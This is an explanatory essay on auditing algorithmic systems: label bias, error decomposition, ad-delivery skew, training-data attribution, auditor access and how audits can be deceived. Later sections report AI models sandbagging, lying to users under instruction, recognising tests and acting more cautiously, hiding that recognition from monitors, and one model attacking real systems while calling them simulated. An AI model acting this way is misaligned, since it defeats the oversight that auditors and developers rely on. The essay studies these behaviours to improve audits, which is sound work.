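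The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The best place to repair a disparity isn't always where it began. The label carried existing inequality in health care into the score, but a manufacturer can change a label much more easily than it can change patients' access to doctors. Other choices in the same tool may matter too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine how the choice of input variables affects which patients the tool identifies.

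Auditors may be able to compare labels without the tool's full data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the same choice between costs and illness. The paper reports that 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, were enough to identify the less biased label.

### Bias, variance and noise

Even if the label is sound, a model can make more errors for one group than another. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide this gap in error rates into three parts, each with its own remedy.

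| Part | Where the errors come from | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit the group's pattern, however much data it has | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | The model's predictions depend too much on which examples were in the training data | Collect more examples from the group |
| Noise | The available inputs don't contain enough information for any model to do better | Measure something new about people |

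"Bias" here is a statistical term and doesn't imply prejudice. The three parts add up to a group's error rate, so the gap between groups *A* and *B* is

(*N*_A − *N*_B) + (*B*_A − *B*_B) + (*V*_A − *V*_B),

where *N* is noise, *B* is bias and *V* is variance. Suppose a model makes errors for 20 percent of women, made up of 6 points of noise, 4 of bias and 10 of variance. For men, the error rate is 12 percent, made up of 5, 4 and 3. Variance accounts for 7 of the 8 points in the gap, so the vendor should collect more data on women.

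To predict how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size, *n*, and fit a curve to each group's errors:

error = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*.

Here *δ* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, *α* sets the size of the rest, and *β* sets how quickly it shrinks. Suppose *α* is 1, *β* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.10 for both men and women. With 10,000 men and 400 women in the data, the error rate is 11 percent for men and 15 percent for women. The whole gap comes from the sample sizes, and data on another 9,600 women would close it.

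The researchers tried this on real data, including census records used to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40 percent. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates.

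Part of the problem may have been missing information about managers. The model failed to identify 41 percent of the high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, compared with 16 percent of the men. In other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54 and 46 percent. Chen and colleagues suggested dividing managerial jobs into finer categories. By contrast, they estimated that more data on authors from the less represented gender might completely close the gap in a model that predicted book ratings from reviews.

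An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples. Separating bias from noise is much harder because it requires knowing how well the best possible model would perform. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers usually don't know this. In the census data, one method estimated the noise for men at between 0.1 and 4 percent, while another estimated it at between 10 and 19 percent. An auditor might recommend a more flexible model based on the first estimate, but collecting new information based on the second.

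The method also takes the labels as given, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their study. An auditor who applied the method to the health-care tool's cost predictions could have missed the main fault, because those predictions were similarly accurate for Black and White patients.

### Discrimination inherited from earlier decisions

A hiring process can pass on discrimination from elsewhere even if everyone in it treats identical applications alike. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) call the effect of a person's group on the decision itself *direct* discrimination. They call the indirect effect *systemic* discrimination, which occurs when discrimination in other decisions changes the person's qualifications or documents. Total discrimination is the sum of the two.

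They measured both in two experiments. In one, they sent invented applications to car-industry firms. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively White names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with experience, the gap was only 4 points. But one previous job raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 10 points, and Black applicants would have found it harder to get that first job.

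To estimate this effect, the researchers counted local vacancies and asked hiring managers how often callbacks led to jobs. They concluded that about half the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic. An auditor who compared only applicants with the same experience would have missed that half. The estimate is less direct than the callback rates because it depends on the managers' answers and assumptions about how people look for work.

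In the other experiment, the researchers had a language model write recommendation letters for invented applicants with identical résumés and either men's or women's names. They then asked real hiring managers to assess three sets of applications.

| Set | Name on the application | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man | A man |
| B | Woman | A man |
| C | Woman | A woman |

The difference between A and B measures direct discrimination, and the difference between B and C measures the effect of the letters. Managers assigned set A a 21 percent higher wage than set C and were substantially more likely to hire from it. When the letters were the same, the differences between men and women were not statistically significant. Almost all the discrimination therefore came from the letters. A matched-pair test that changed only the name would have found no significant discrimination by the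 managers and missed the effect of the letters.

This split can depend on the order of the changes, as in the ranking-tool example. Bohren and colleagues changed the name first and then the letter. A fourth set, with men's names and letters written for women, would show whether changing the letter first gives the same split.

Auditors also have to decide how far back to look. They could include reference letters and first jobs, or go back to schools and housing. Each choice gives a different figure for systemic discrimination, so an audit report should list the earlier decisions it covers. An employer may be unable to change most of those decisions, but it could stop asking for reference letters.

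### Isolating ad delivery from outside

Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access to the tool they studied. They note that outsiders can often document a disparity but can only guess at its mechanism. Two studies of online advertising avoided much of this guesswork by controlling everything an ordinary customer could control.

An advertiser on Facebook writes an ad, chooses who may see it, and sets a budget. The platform then decides which of those people see it. If mostly men see a job ad, the advertiser's choices or the platform's could be the cause. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on ads to find out. When they kept the targeted audience and the bidding the same and changed only the content, a bodybuilding ad could reach an audience that was over 80 percent men, and a cosmetics ad could reach one that was over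 90 percent women.

Budget also affected who saw the ads. With identical ads and the same target audience, men made up more than 55 percent of the people reached at very low budgets and less than 45 percent at high ones. This is probably because advertisers with small budgets lose auctions for the users whom other advertisers value most.

Facebook might have been responding to users, by showing an ad to more men after men clicked on it. To test this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so people saw only a white square while the image data remained in the file. Facebook still delivered the ads to different audiences. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified the images and adjusted the delivery.

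The researchers also ran real job ads with the same targeting. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent White, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black. The researchers point out that these figures describe their own ads and can't show how employment ads reach people in general.

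Facebook could still reply that it was showing jobs to the people best qualified for them. To rule this out, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications but had different proportions of male and female workers. For example, 98 percent of delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's were men, while more than half of those at the grocery service Instacart were women.

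The researchers ran both ads at the same time for the same audience, so differences in who was online or in competing advertisers' bids should have affected both ads equally. LinkedIn reports viewers' county but not their gender, so the researchers built an audience from North Carolina's voter records, with only men from half the state's counties and only women from the other half.

Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger proportion of men than the Instacart ad, and the difference was statistically significant. Imana and colleagues found no such difference on LinkedIn, but LinkedIn's delivery may still have been skewed. Some ads appeared only about 340 times, and with samples that small the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 percentage points or more. With 3,000 appearances for each ad, it could detect a gap of about 4 points.

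Both studies traced the skew to the platform's delivery system, but they couldn't identify the fault inside it. The system might have learned the skew from past job ads, or its designers might have given too much weight to predicted clicks. Only someone with access to the system could compare those explanations.

Locating the faulty stage also doesn't guarantee a good remedy. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed Meta to reduce the disparity in this way. The researchers also tested an alternative that reached more people in every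 group at a lower cost.

### Attribution in large language models

If the ranking tool's language model describes women's careers less favourably than men's, the vendor may want to know which training texts are responsible. METR's proposal to retrain a model without part of its data would test one suspected group of texts. Retraining once for each of billions of texts is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect of removing each one.

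Many use influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if its developers retrained it without a given text. When they remove one of *n* training texts, the model's error on a test text changes by roughly

(1/*n*) × *g*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(train).

Each *g* is a list of numbers showing how the error on a text would change with a slight increase in each of the model's weights. *H* is a table of how those numbers change as the weights change. If the result is positive, removing the training text would make the model less likely to produce the test text, so the training text probably contributed to it.

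For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use simplified versions of it, and the results can be unreliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. It also says that calculating Shapley values for training data by repeated retraining is infeasible even for moderately sized models.

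Results can also look convincing for the wrong reason. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations on language models' training texts did not explicitly check whether the highest-ranked texts had the property that mattered. For example, an auditor who asks which texts taught a model to call nurses "she" might get a list of documents about hospitals. These could rank highly because they share a subject with the question, even if few mention a nurse's gender.

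Different methods of tracing a model's behavior to its training data can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view of the data's influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For instance, a developer in a copyright dispute might pick the one that attributes the least influence to the plaintiff's books. Auditors should choose their methods before they see the results, and report the results of every method.

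The best check of an attribution method is to remove the texts it ranks highest and retrain the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this test to validate a measure that needs less computation. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) explains that repeated retraining takes so much computation that researchers also judge methods by how well they work for other tasks, such as selecting good training data.

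Some researchers think attribution should be judged by its usefulness. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should help developers decide what to train on, but acknowledges that the texts with the most influence in the past may not be the best ones to use next. This standard suits a developer planning a new model, but an auditor investigating a harm needs to know what caused it, and a method that selects good training data may not identify the cause.

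### Students and Upstart

Most organisations would have to start tracing a harm without a confirmed explanation like Obermeyer's. The 37 students in the classroom exercise that Black and colleagues describe struggled even with the first step. Some members of the team that chose organ transplants said the model would decide who *should* receive an organ, while others said it would predict who *would* receive one at a given hospital. This resembles the confusion between needing health care and receiving it, and a team that overlooks the difference can't recognise the label as a possible cause of the harm.

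The teams' remedies often had little connection to the causes they had proposed. The child-welfare team suggested choosing training cases at random. A team that studied online exam monitoring suggested reducing errors by telling students which behaviour the software would flag as possible cheating. That might help honest students avoid a false accusation, but it wouldn't explain why the software made mistakes.

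Professional investigators can run out of time. In 2020 the lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, to have its model investigated. The NAACP was concerned that the model used information about applicants' education, such as which college they attended. The investigators found a legally relevant difference between the rates at which the model selected Black and White applicants.

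Under US discrimination law, a company may have to replace a discriminatory model if an alternative performs equally well and discriminates less. The investigators looked for such an alternative by training models on different combinations of input variables. Even 20 variables allow more than a million combinations, so this search can take a long time unless the investigators know which variables to suspect.

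The investigators found a less discriminatory model, but it was less accurate. Relman Colfax argued that the loss of accuracy was small enough for the two models to count as equivalent, though the law has no exact rule on this. By the time the investigators finished, Upstart had updated the model they were studying.

Black and colleagues think the investigators might have found a better alternative sooner with tools that examined the whole pipeline. Nobody has tested that on Upstart's model, and the fault may have been in the inputs. But the case shows that a finding about which stage caused a harm can be out of date by the time investigators reach it.

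### Testing attribution on planted faults

Auditors seldom know the true cause of a real harm, so they can't tell how often their methods find it. Researchers can solve this by planting faults themselves, as Karlaš and colleagues did when they flipped labels. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trains language models on invented facts, so that a model can only have learned each fact from the documents that state it. The benchmark also changes one property of the training data at a time, to show what affects a method's accuracy.

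In both cases the answer was in the training data. A more useful test for auditors would plant faults at different stages of the pipeline. Researchers could build 60 versions of the ranking tool and randomly assign each one a fault in the sample of applicants, the label, the language model, the threshold or the page layout, or no fault at all. With six possible answers, someone guessing at random would get about 10 right. A method would need at least 16 right for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

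Researchers should also record how often each method leads auditors to blame a stage that has no fault, since a vendor could spend a lot of money on the wrong repair. Some versions should have two faults that do little harm separately but a lot together, to test whether a method detects both. The auditors should then repair whatever they blamed, and the researchers should measure the gap again on new applicants. The researchers should set a deadline for the audit, because a correct answer is much less useful once the vendor has replaced the model.

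## How much access does each audit need, and how can it be deceived?

A university researcher who tests the ranking tool with made-up résumés can't be sure that the vendor has connected her to the version employers use. The vendor's own engineers can check, but they aren't independent of the vendor. Outside auditors therefore ask for more access, and companies resist. Even extensive access helps only if what the company shows the auditors is genuine.

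### Too little, or a minimum?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss too much. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Their tests can prove that a fault exists but not that the model is free of faults. Black-box auditors also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of its filters, and their results give developers few clues about what to repair.

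One example is a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only look for flattery in conversations with the chatbot. A white-box auditor can also train a simple program to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a batch of neutral answers, although the program may have failed because it was too simple.

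White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, which restored the hidden abilities of both models in the sandbagging game. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. For instance, an auditor who knows that a model's training examples came from an unrepresentative group of people has a better idea of which biases to look for. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can do harm by leading people to trust a system that needs more scrutiny. Three of Casper's co-authors worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access.

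In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. A company might instead offer its training data, but the same data can produce many different models, depending on the settings, so it can't show how a particular model behaves. A description of the training procedure can't show this either, but it can reveal questionable choices. For example, around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An audit of the procedure might have made it justify the weighting sooner.

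Only the trained model shows how the system responds to a given input. Black-box tests are also easy to repeat, and they still work if the developer changes the system's design. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They propose that auditors decide what claim to test, then ask for any further access the test requires. For New York's impact ratios, they doubt that auditors need more than black-box access and a realistic set of applicants.

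Neither paper says that black-box access is enough for every audit. They differ more over whether it is a reliable starting point. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the auditor and the public use the same system. Cen and Alur leave protection against manipulation to later work.

### Who has to prove what

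Cen and Alur also show that an audit's result can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a law allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates. Let *g* be the true gap minus 5, so the ranking tool complies if *g* ≤ 0. An auditor runs the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It selects about half of them, and the auditor finds a gap of 8 points.

With these numbers, an auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly overturning the legal presumption needs a margin of about 3.7 points. If the law presumes that the tool complies, the tool passes, because the auditor can fail it only when the observed gap is above 8.7 points. If the law presumes that it doesn't comply, the tool fails, because the vendor has to show an observed gap below 1.3 points.

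The presumption also affects whether companies benefit from supplying more data or less. With only 100 people in each group, the margin grows to 11.6 points. A tool presumed to comply would then pass with a gap of 16 points, so an employer with something to hide would benefit from handing over few records. A tool presumed not to comply couldn't pass even if the observed gap were zero, so the employer would have to find more records. New York's law doesn't name a presumption, and it lets employers leave out historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as they disclose the omission.

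### Why companies refuse

Companies that limit auditors' access mainly say they are protecting trade secrets. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out that someone with the training data, the training procedure, the model's design and the trained model could rebuild the whole system. They think the training procedure reveals the most intellectual property of the four. Someone with only black-box access could also reconstruct a model by making enough queries, so they suggest that a limit on queries might be appropriate. Training data can also contain personal information, and someone who stole a model's weights could misuse the model.

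Casper and colleagues add that an audit might expose poor performance or careless management, which could damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. They think companies can manage the risk of leaks. Auditors could run white-box tools on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements. AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, who may take more secrets with them than an auditor would.

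Companies and auditors also disagree about publication. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators work. Another person told Reuters that information the companies regard as secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

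In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Amodei would let Anthropic redact proprietary and security-sensitive information, but not merely unfavourable findings. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects disputes over redactions to be commercial and political. She also calls placing auditors inside a company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, shares that concern. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none.

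Some outside reviews involve much less access than any of these proposals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They call the review "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it, but they are unlikely to notice a fact that the company left out.

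### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues argue that this dispute leaves out two other things auditors need, data and computing power. In experiments published in November 2026, they varied all three together to find out when one can replace another.

In each experiment, a "probe" stood in for the auditor. Goyal and colleagues trained this small neural network to reach a verdict from whatever the auditor could see. They trained probes 64 times for each combination of access, amount of data and probe size, varying the random starting points and the data. They then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If a probe with little access and 1,000 queries does as well as one with full access and 100 queries, an auditor could negotiate for more queries instead of more access.

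| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data | 1,500 small classifiers trained on artificial data | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen |
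| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three internal layers | Prediction, raw score, three internal layers | Reply, word probabilities, internal activity at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Weights in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness task, data and computing power mattered most. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the probe had at least 10,000 weights. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information an auditor needs, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them. If an auditor only counted yes-or-no decisions and about half were positive, the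 estimated gap would have a standard error of 10 points with 50 queries per group and about 2 points with 1,000.

For the other two tasks, the researchers measured how well a probe separated dishonest answers from honest ones. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more likely to be dishonest than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

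To simulate manipulation, the researchers replaced some of the model's answers with its answers to similar inputs that had received the opposite decision. Probes that saw only the final decisions scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. Full access therefore brought the average to only about 0.7. Beyond about 100 queries per model, extra data made little difference.

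The lie-detection task used conversations in which each language model had instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The table shows average scores.

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No internal activity | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Internal activity near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Probes given one internal layer did slightly better with 100 conversations than probes given none did with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and with the most data, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Full access improved the score by 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access for another.

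These probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model lied by changing its usual answer when the situation suggested possible harm, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to 0.5. More training data tended to make the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to lie, which is of little use if it lies for another reason.

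### What follows for stage and end-to-end audits

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had five inputs and fewer than 900 weights, so the results may not hold for a large commercial system. The researchers also trained their probes on more than a thousand similar models whose true behaviour they knew, which an auditor of the ranking tool couldn't do. Their trade-off curves show the best of the 64 runs on the test cases, which makes every combination look better than an auditor should expect.

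Still, the fairness result fits what statisticians would predict, and it favours end-to-end audits. An auditor who wants to compare men's and women's selection rates should ask for more cases before asking for the model's weights. Goyal and colleagues used at most 100 queries per estimate, far fewer than an auditor needs to distinguish a selection rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent.

The manipulation result limits this advantage, because more cases won't help if the vendor chooses which answers to report. The auditor then needs either internal evidence or a way to collect answers independently, such as sending applications through the public form. Even internal evidence may not be genuine if the vendor supplies it. In the experiment, the model did produce the internal activity while processing the substituted input. The researchers didn't test a developer who invented the activity,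 though they expect inventing several consistent layers to be harder than changing one decision.

An auditor of a pre-trained model has more reason to insist on internal access, at least when looking for familiar kinds of lies. The experiments provide no direct evidence about dataset audits, because no probe had access to the training data of the model it audited, and the hidden-objective game didn't separate the value of the data from that of the weights.

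### A different model from the public one

In April 2025 Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick. An "experimental" version had reached second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had customised that version for conversation and did not offer it for download. The version people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

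Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. The votes may have fairly measured the model that visitors saw, but it was a mistake to treat the result as evidence about a different model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores can mislead people even if every test is honest. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the company tested, as well as which one it released.

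Substitution can also happen after a model's release, when companies sell access to it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Llama models with answers from the weights Meta published, and found differences for 11 of the services. This doesn't prove dishonesty, because a company may compress a model to save money or use different settings. But a test of the original model might not apply to what those companies' customers received.

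*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that undisclosed substitution also undermines research and benchmark tests run through such services. A provider might replace the model for only some requests, which is harder to notice. Suppose the advertised model gets 10 percent of questions wrong and a cheaper one gets 30 percent wrong. If the provider sends a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the overall error rate rises from 10 to 12 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, an auditor would need about 3,800 answers from the service and as many from a genuine copy of the advertised model.

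Newer tests try to detect substitution with fewer resources. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) concerns relays, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. It covers 16 models from 10 families, and includes swaps between similar models and relays that send only some requests elsewhere. The test compares a service with a reference record of the claimed model's behaviour. An outside auditor of the ranking tool usually lacks the trusted copy needed to make such a record.

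### When a model recognises a test

Even the right model may behave differently during an audit. A model that identifies a likely test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but auditors can't assume it will act the same way elsewhere. Developers often have one AI model monitor another's actions and written reasoning, which might reveal that the second model has identified a likely test. But the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that make monitoring possible appear to be weakening.

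Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. Krywko reports that the average effect was small, but that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

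Systems behaved differently during tests before language models existed. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Chiodo similarly recommends observing AI models without signs that they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling everyday use won't reveal new problems before they happen.

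Both points are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the system. A résumé-ranking tool handles thousands of real résumés, and a made-up one can look exactly like them, so a hidden test is practical and representative. A model that might sabotage its developer could behave well for months, so auditors have to create unusual situations that it may recognise as tests. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude attacked real systems while describing them as simulated.

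### Linking the data to the model

In a stage audit, the dataset that a company shows may not be the one it used. This can happen by accident, because developers clean and combine their data many times and an engineer may send the wrong version. Membership inference can test whether a model was trained on particular records, but it can't confirm that an entire dataset is the one the company used.

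The simplest safeguard is to publish a cryptographic hash of the dataset, the kind of file fingerprint that investigators used to find known images in LAION-5B. If the ranking tool's vendor publishes the hash before training, an auditor can later check that the file is still identical. A computer that processes a gigabyte per second can hash ten terabytes in under three hours. The vendor can also hash each record and arrange the hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs until only one is left. The vendor can then prove that a record is among a billion by revealing about 30 hashes, without showing the other records.

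A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed. The vendor could still train on another file, or add records that the auditor never sees. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this by proposing a "proof of training data", a procedure for convincing someone that certain data produced a given set of weights.

In one procedure, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives them to an auditor, along with the training data and code. The auditor repeats some of the training between one copy and the next and checks that the result nearly matches the saved copy. The auditor can also test whether each copy does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on, because models temporarily fit recent examples more closely. The developer has to commit to its random choices in advance so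 that it can't pick convenient ones later.

The amount of computing an audit needs depends on how much training the auditor repeats. If the developer saved 1,000 intervals of equal length and the auditor repeats 50 chosen at random, the audit takes about 5 percent of the original computing. If the developer falsified half the intervals, the auditor is almost certain to find at least one. If it falsified only one, the chance is 5 percent. This is a serious gap because a small number of poisoned documents can compromise a large model. The auditor also has to see the data and the weights, which many companies refuse to show.

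### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs for audits. A developer publishes fingerprints of its data and weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can ask a question about the data or the weights and receive an answer, with a proof that the developer calculated it from the same data or weights that were fingerprinted. The data and weights stay secret, but the model's general design has to be public.

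For example, the auditor could supply 2,000 test applications and ask for the ranking tool's impact ratio. The vendor couldn't invent a better figure or calculate it with a different model. But producing such a proof takes much more computing than calculating the ratio, especially if the proof covers training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated their method on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which need far less computing than a large language model. A valid proof also can't show that the labels are fair, and it can show that employers receive the same model only if the vendor supplies a proof with every score.

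Secure hardware offers a cheaper way to check the model in use. Some processors can run programs in a protected area that the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. The processor signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the software and model inside. An auditor can test the model there, and an employer can later check that the live service produces the same fingerprint. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for *Attestable Audits*, using the language model Llama 3.1. The prototype lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

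The extra computing time can be small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that most typical language-model requests slowed by less than 7 percent on Nvidia's H100 processors. The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the processor and its manufacturer. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical control of a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections of several widely used processors. A company under audit often has that control, so auditors may also need to inspect the building.

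With secure hardware, a fingerprint of the model and the protected software can confirm that the service is running the audited model. Any change to either one changes the fingerprint, so employers can see that the old audit may no longer apply. The origin of the training data needs separate proof, and the fingerprint does not cover what happens outside the protected area, such as a recruiter reading only the first page of results.

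### Which audit is hardest to game?

For routine decisions, undisclosed end-to-end tests seem hardest to cheat. The ranking tool's vendor would have to distinguish the auditor's applications from everyone else's, whereas it could deceive a dataset auditor who has no proof of which data trained the model just by sending a different file. The advantage disappears if the vendor supplies the outcome records itself, as it can in many of New York's audits. It also doesn't extend to rare, dangerous behaviour that ordinary use might never reveal.

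Researchers could test this reasoning with a contest. Some teams would build versions of the ranking tool with known faults and earn a reward for getting them past an auditor. Other teams would build sound versions. The organisers would randomly assign each tool to a dataset audit, a white-box model audit or an undisclosed end-to-end test, and give every auditor the same budget. Some dataset auditors should also receive proofs of training data, to measure how much the proofs improve detection.

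If one kind of audit catches 50 percent of the faulty tools and another catches 75 percent, the contest would need about 55 faulty tools for each kind of audit to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Results on the sound tools would show how often auditors accuse honest vendors. The organisers should then tell the teams how the audits worked and repeat the contest, because an audit that succeeds only while its methods are secret won't work for long. They should also record how much each deception cost, since a vendor has little reason to cheat if repairing the tool is cheaper.
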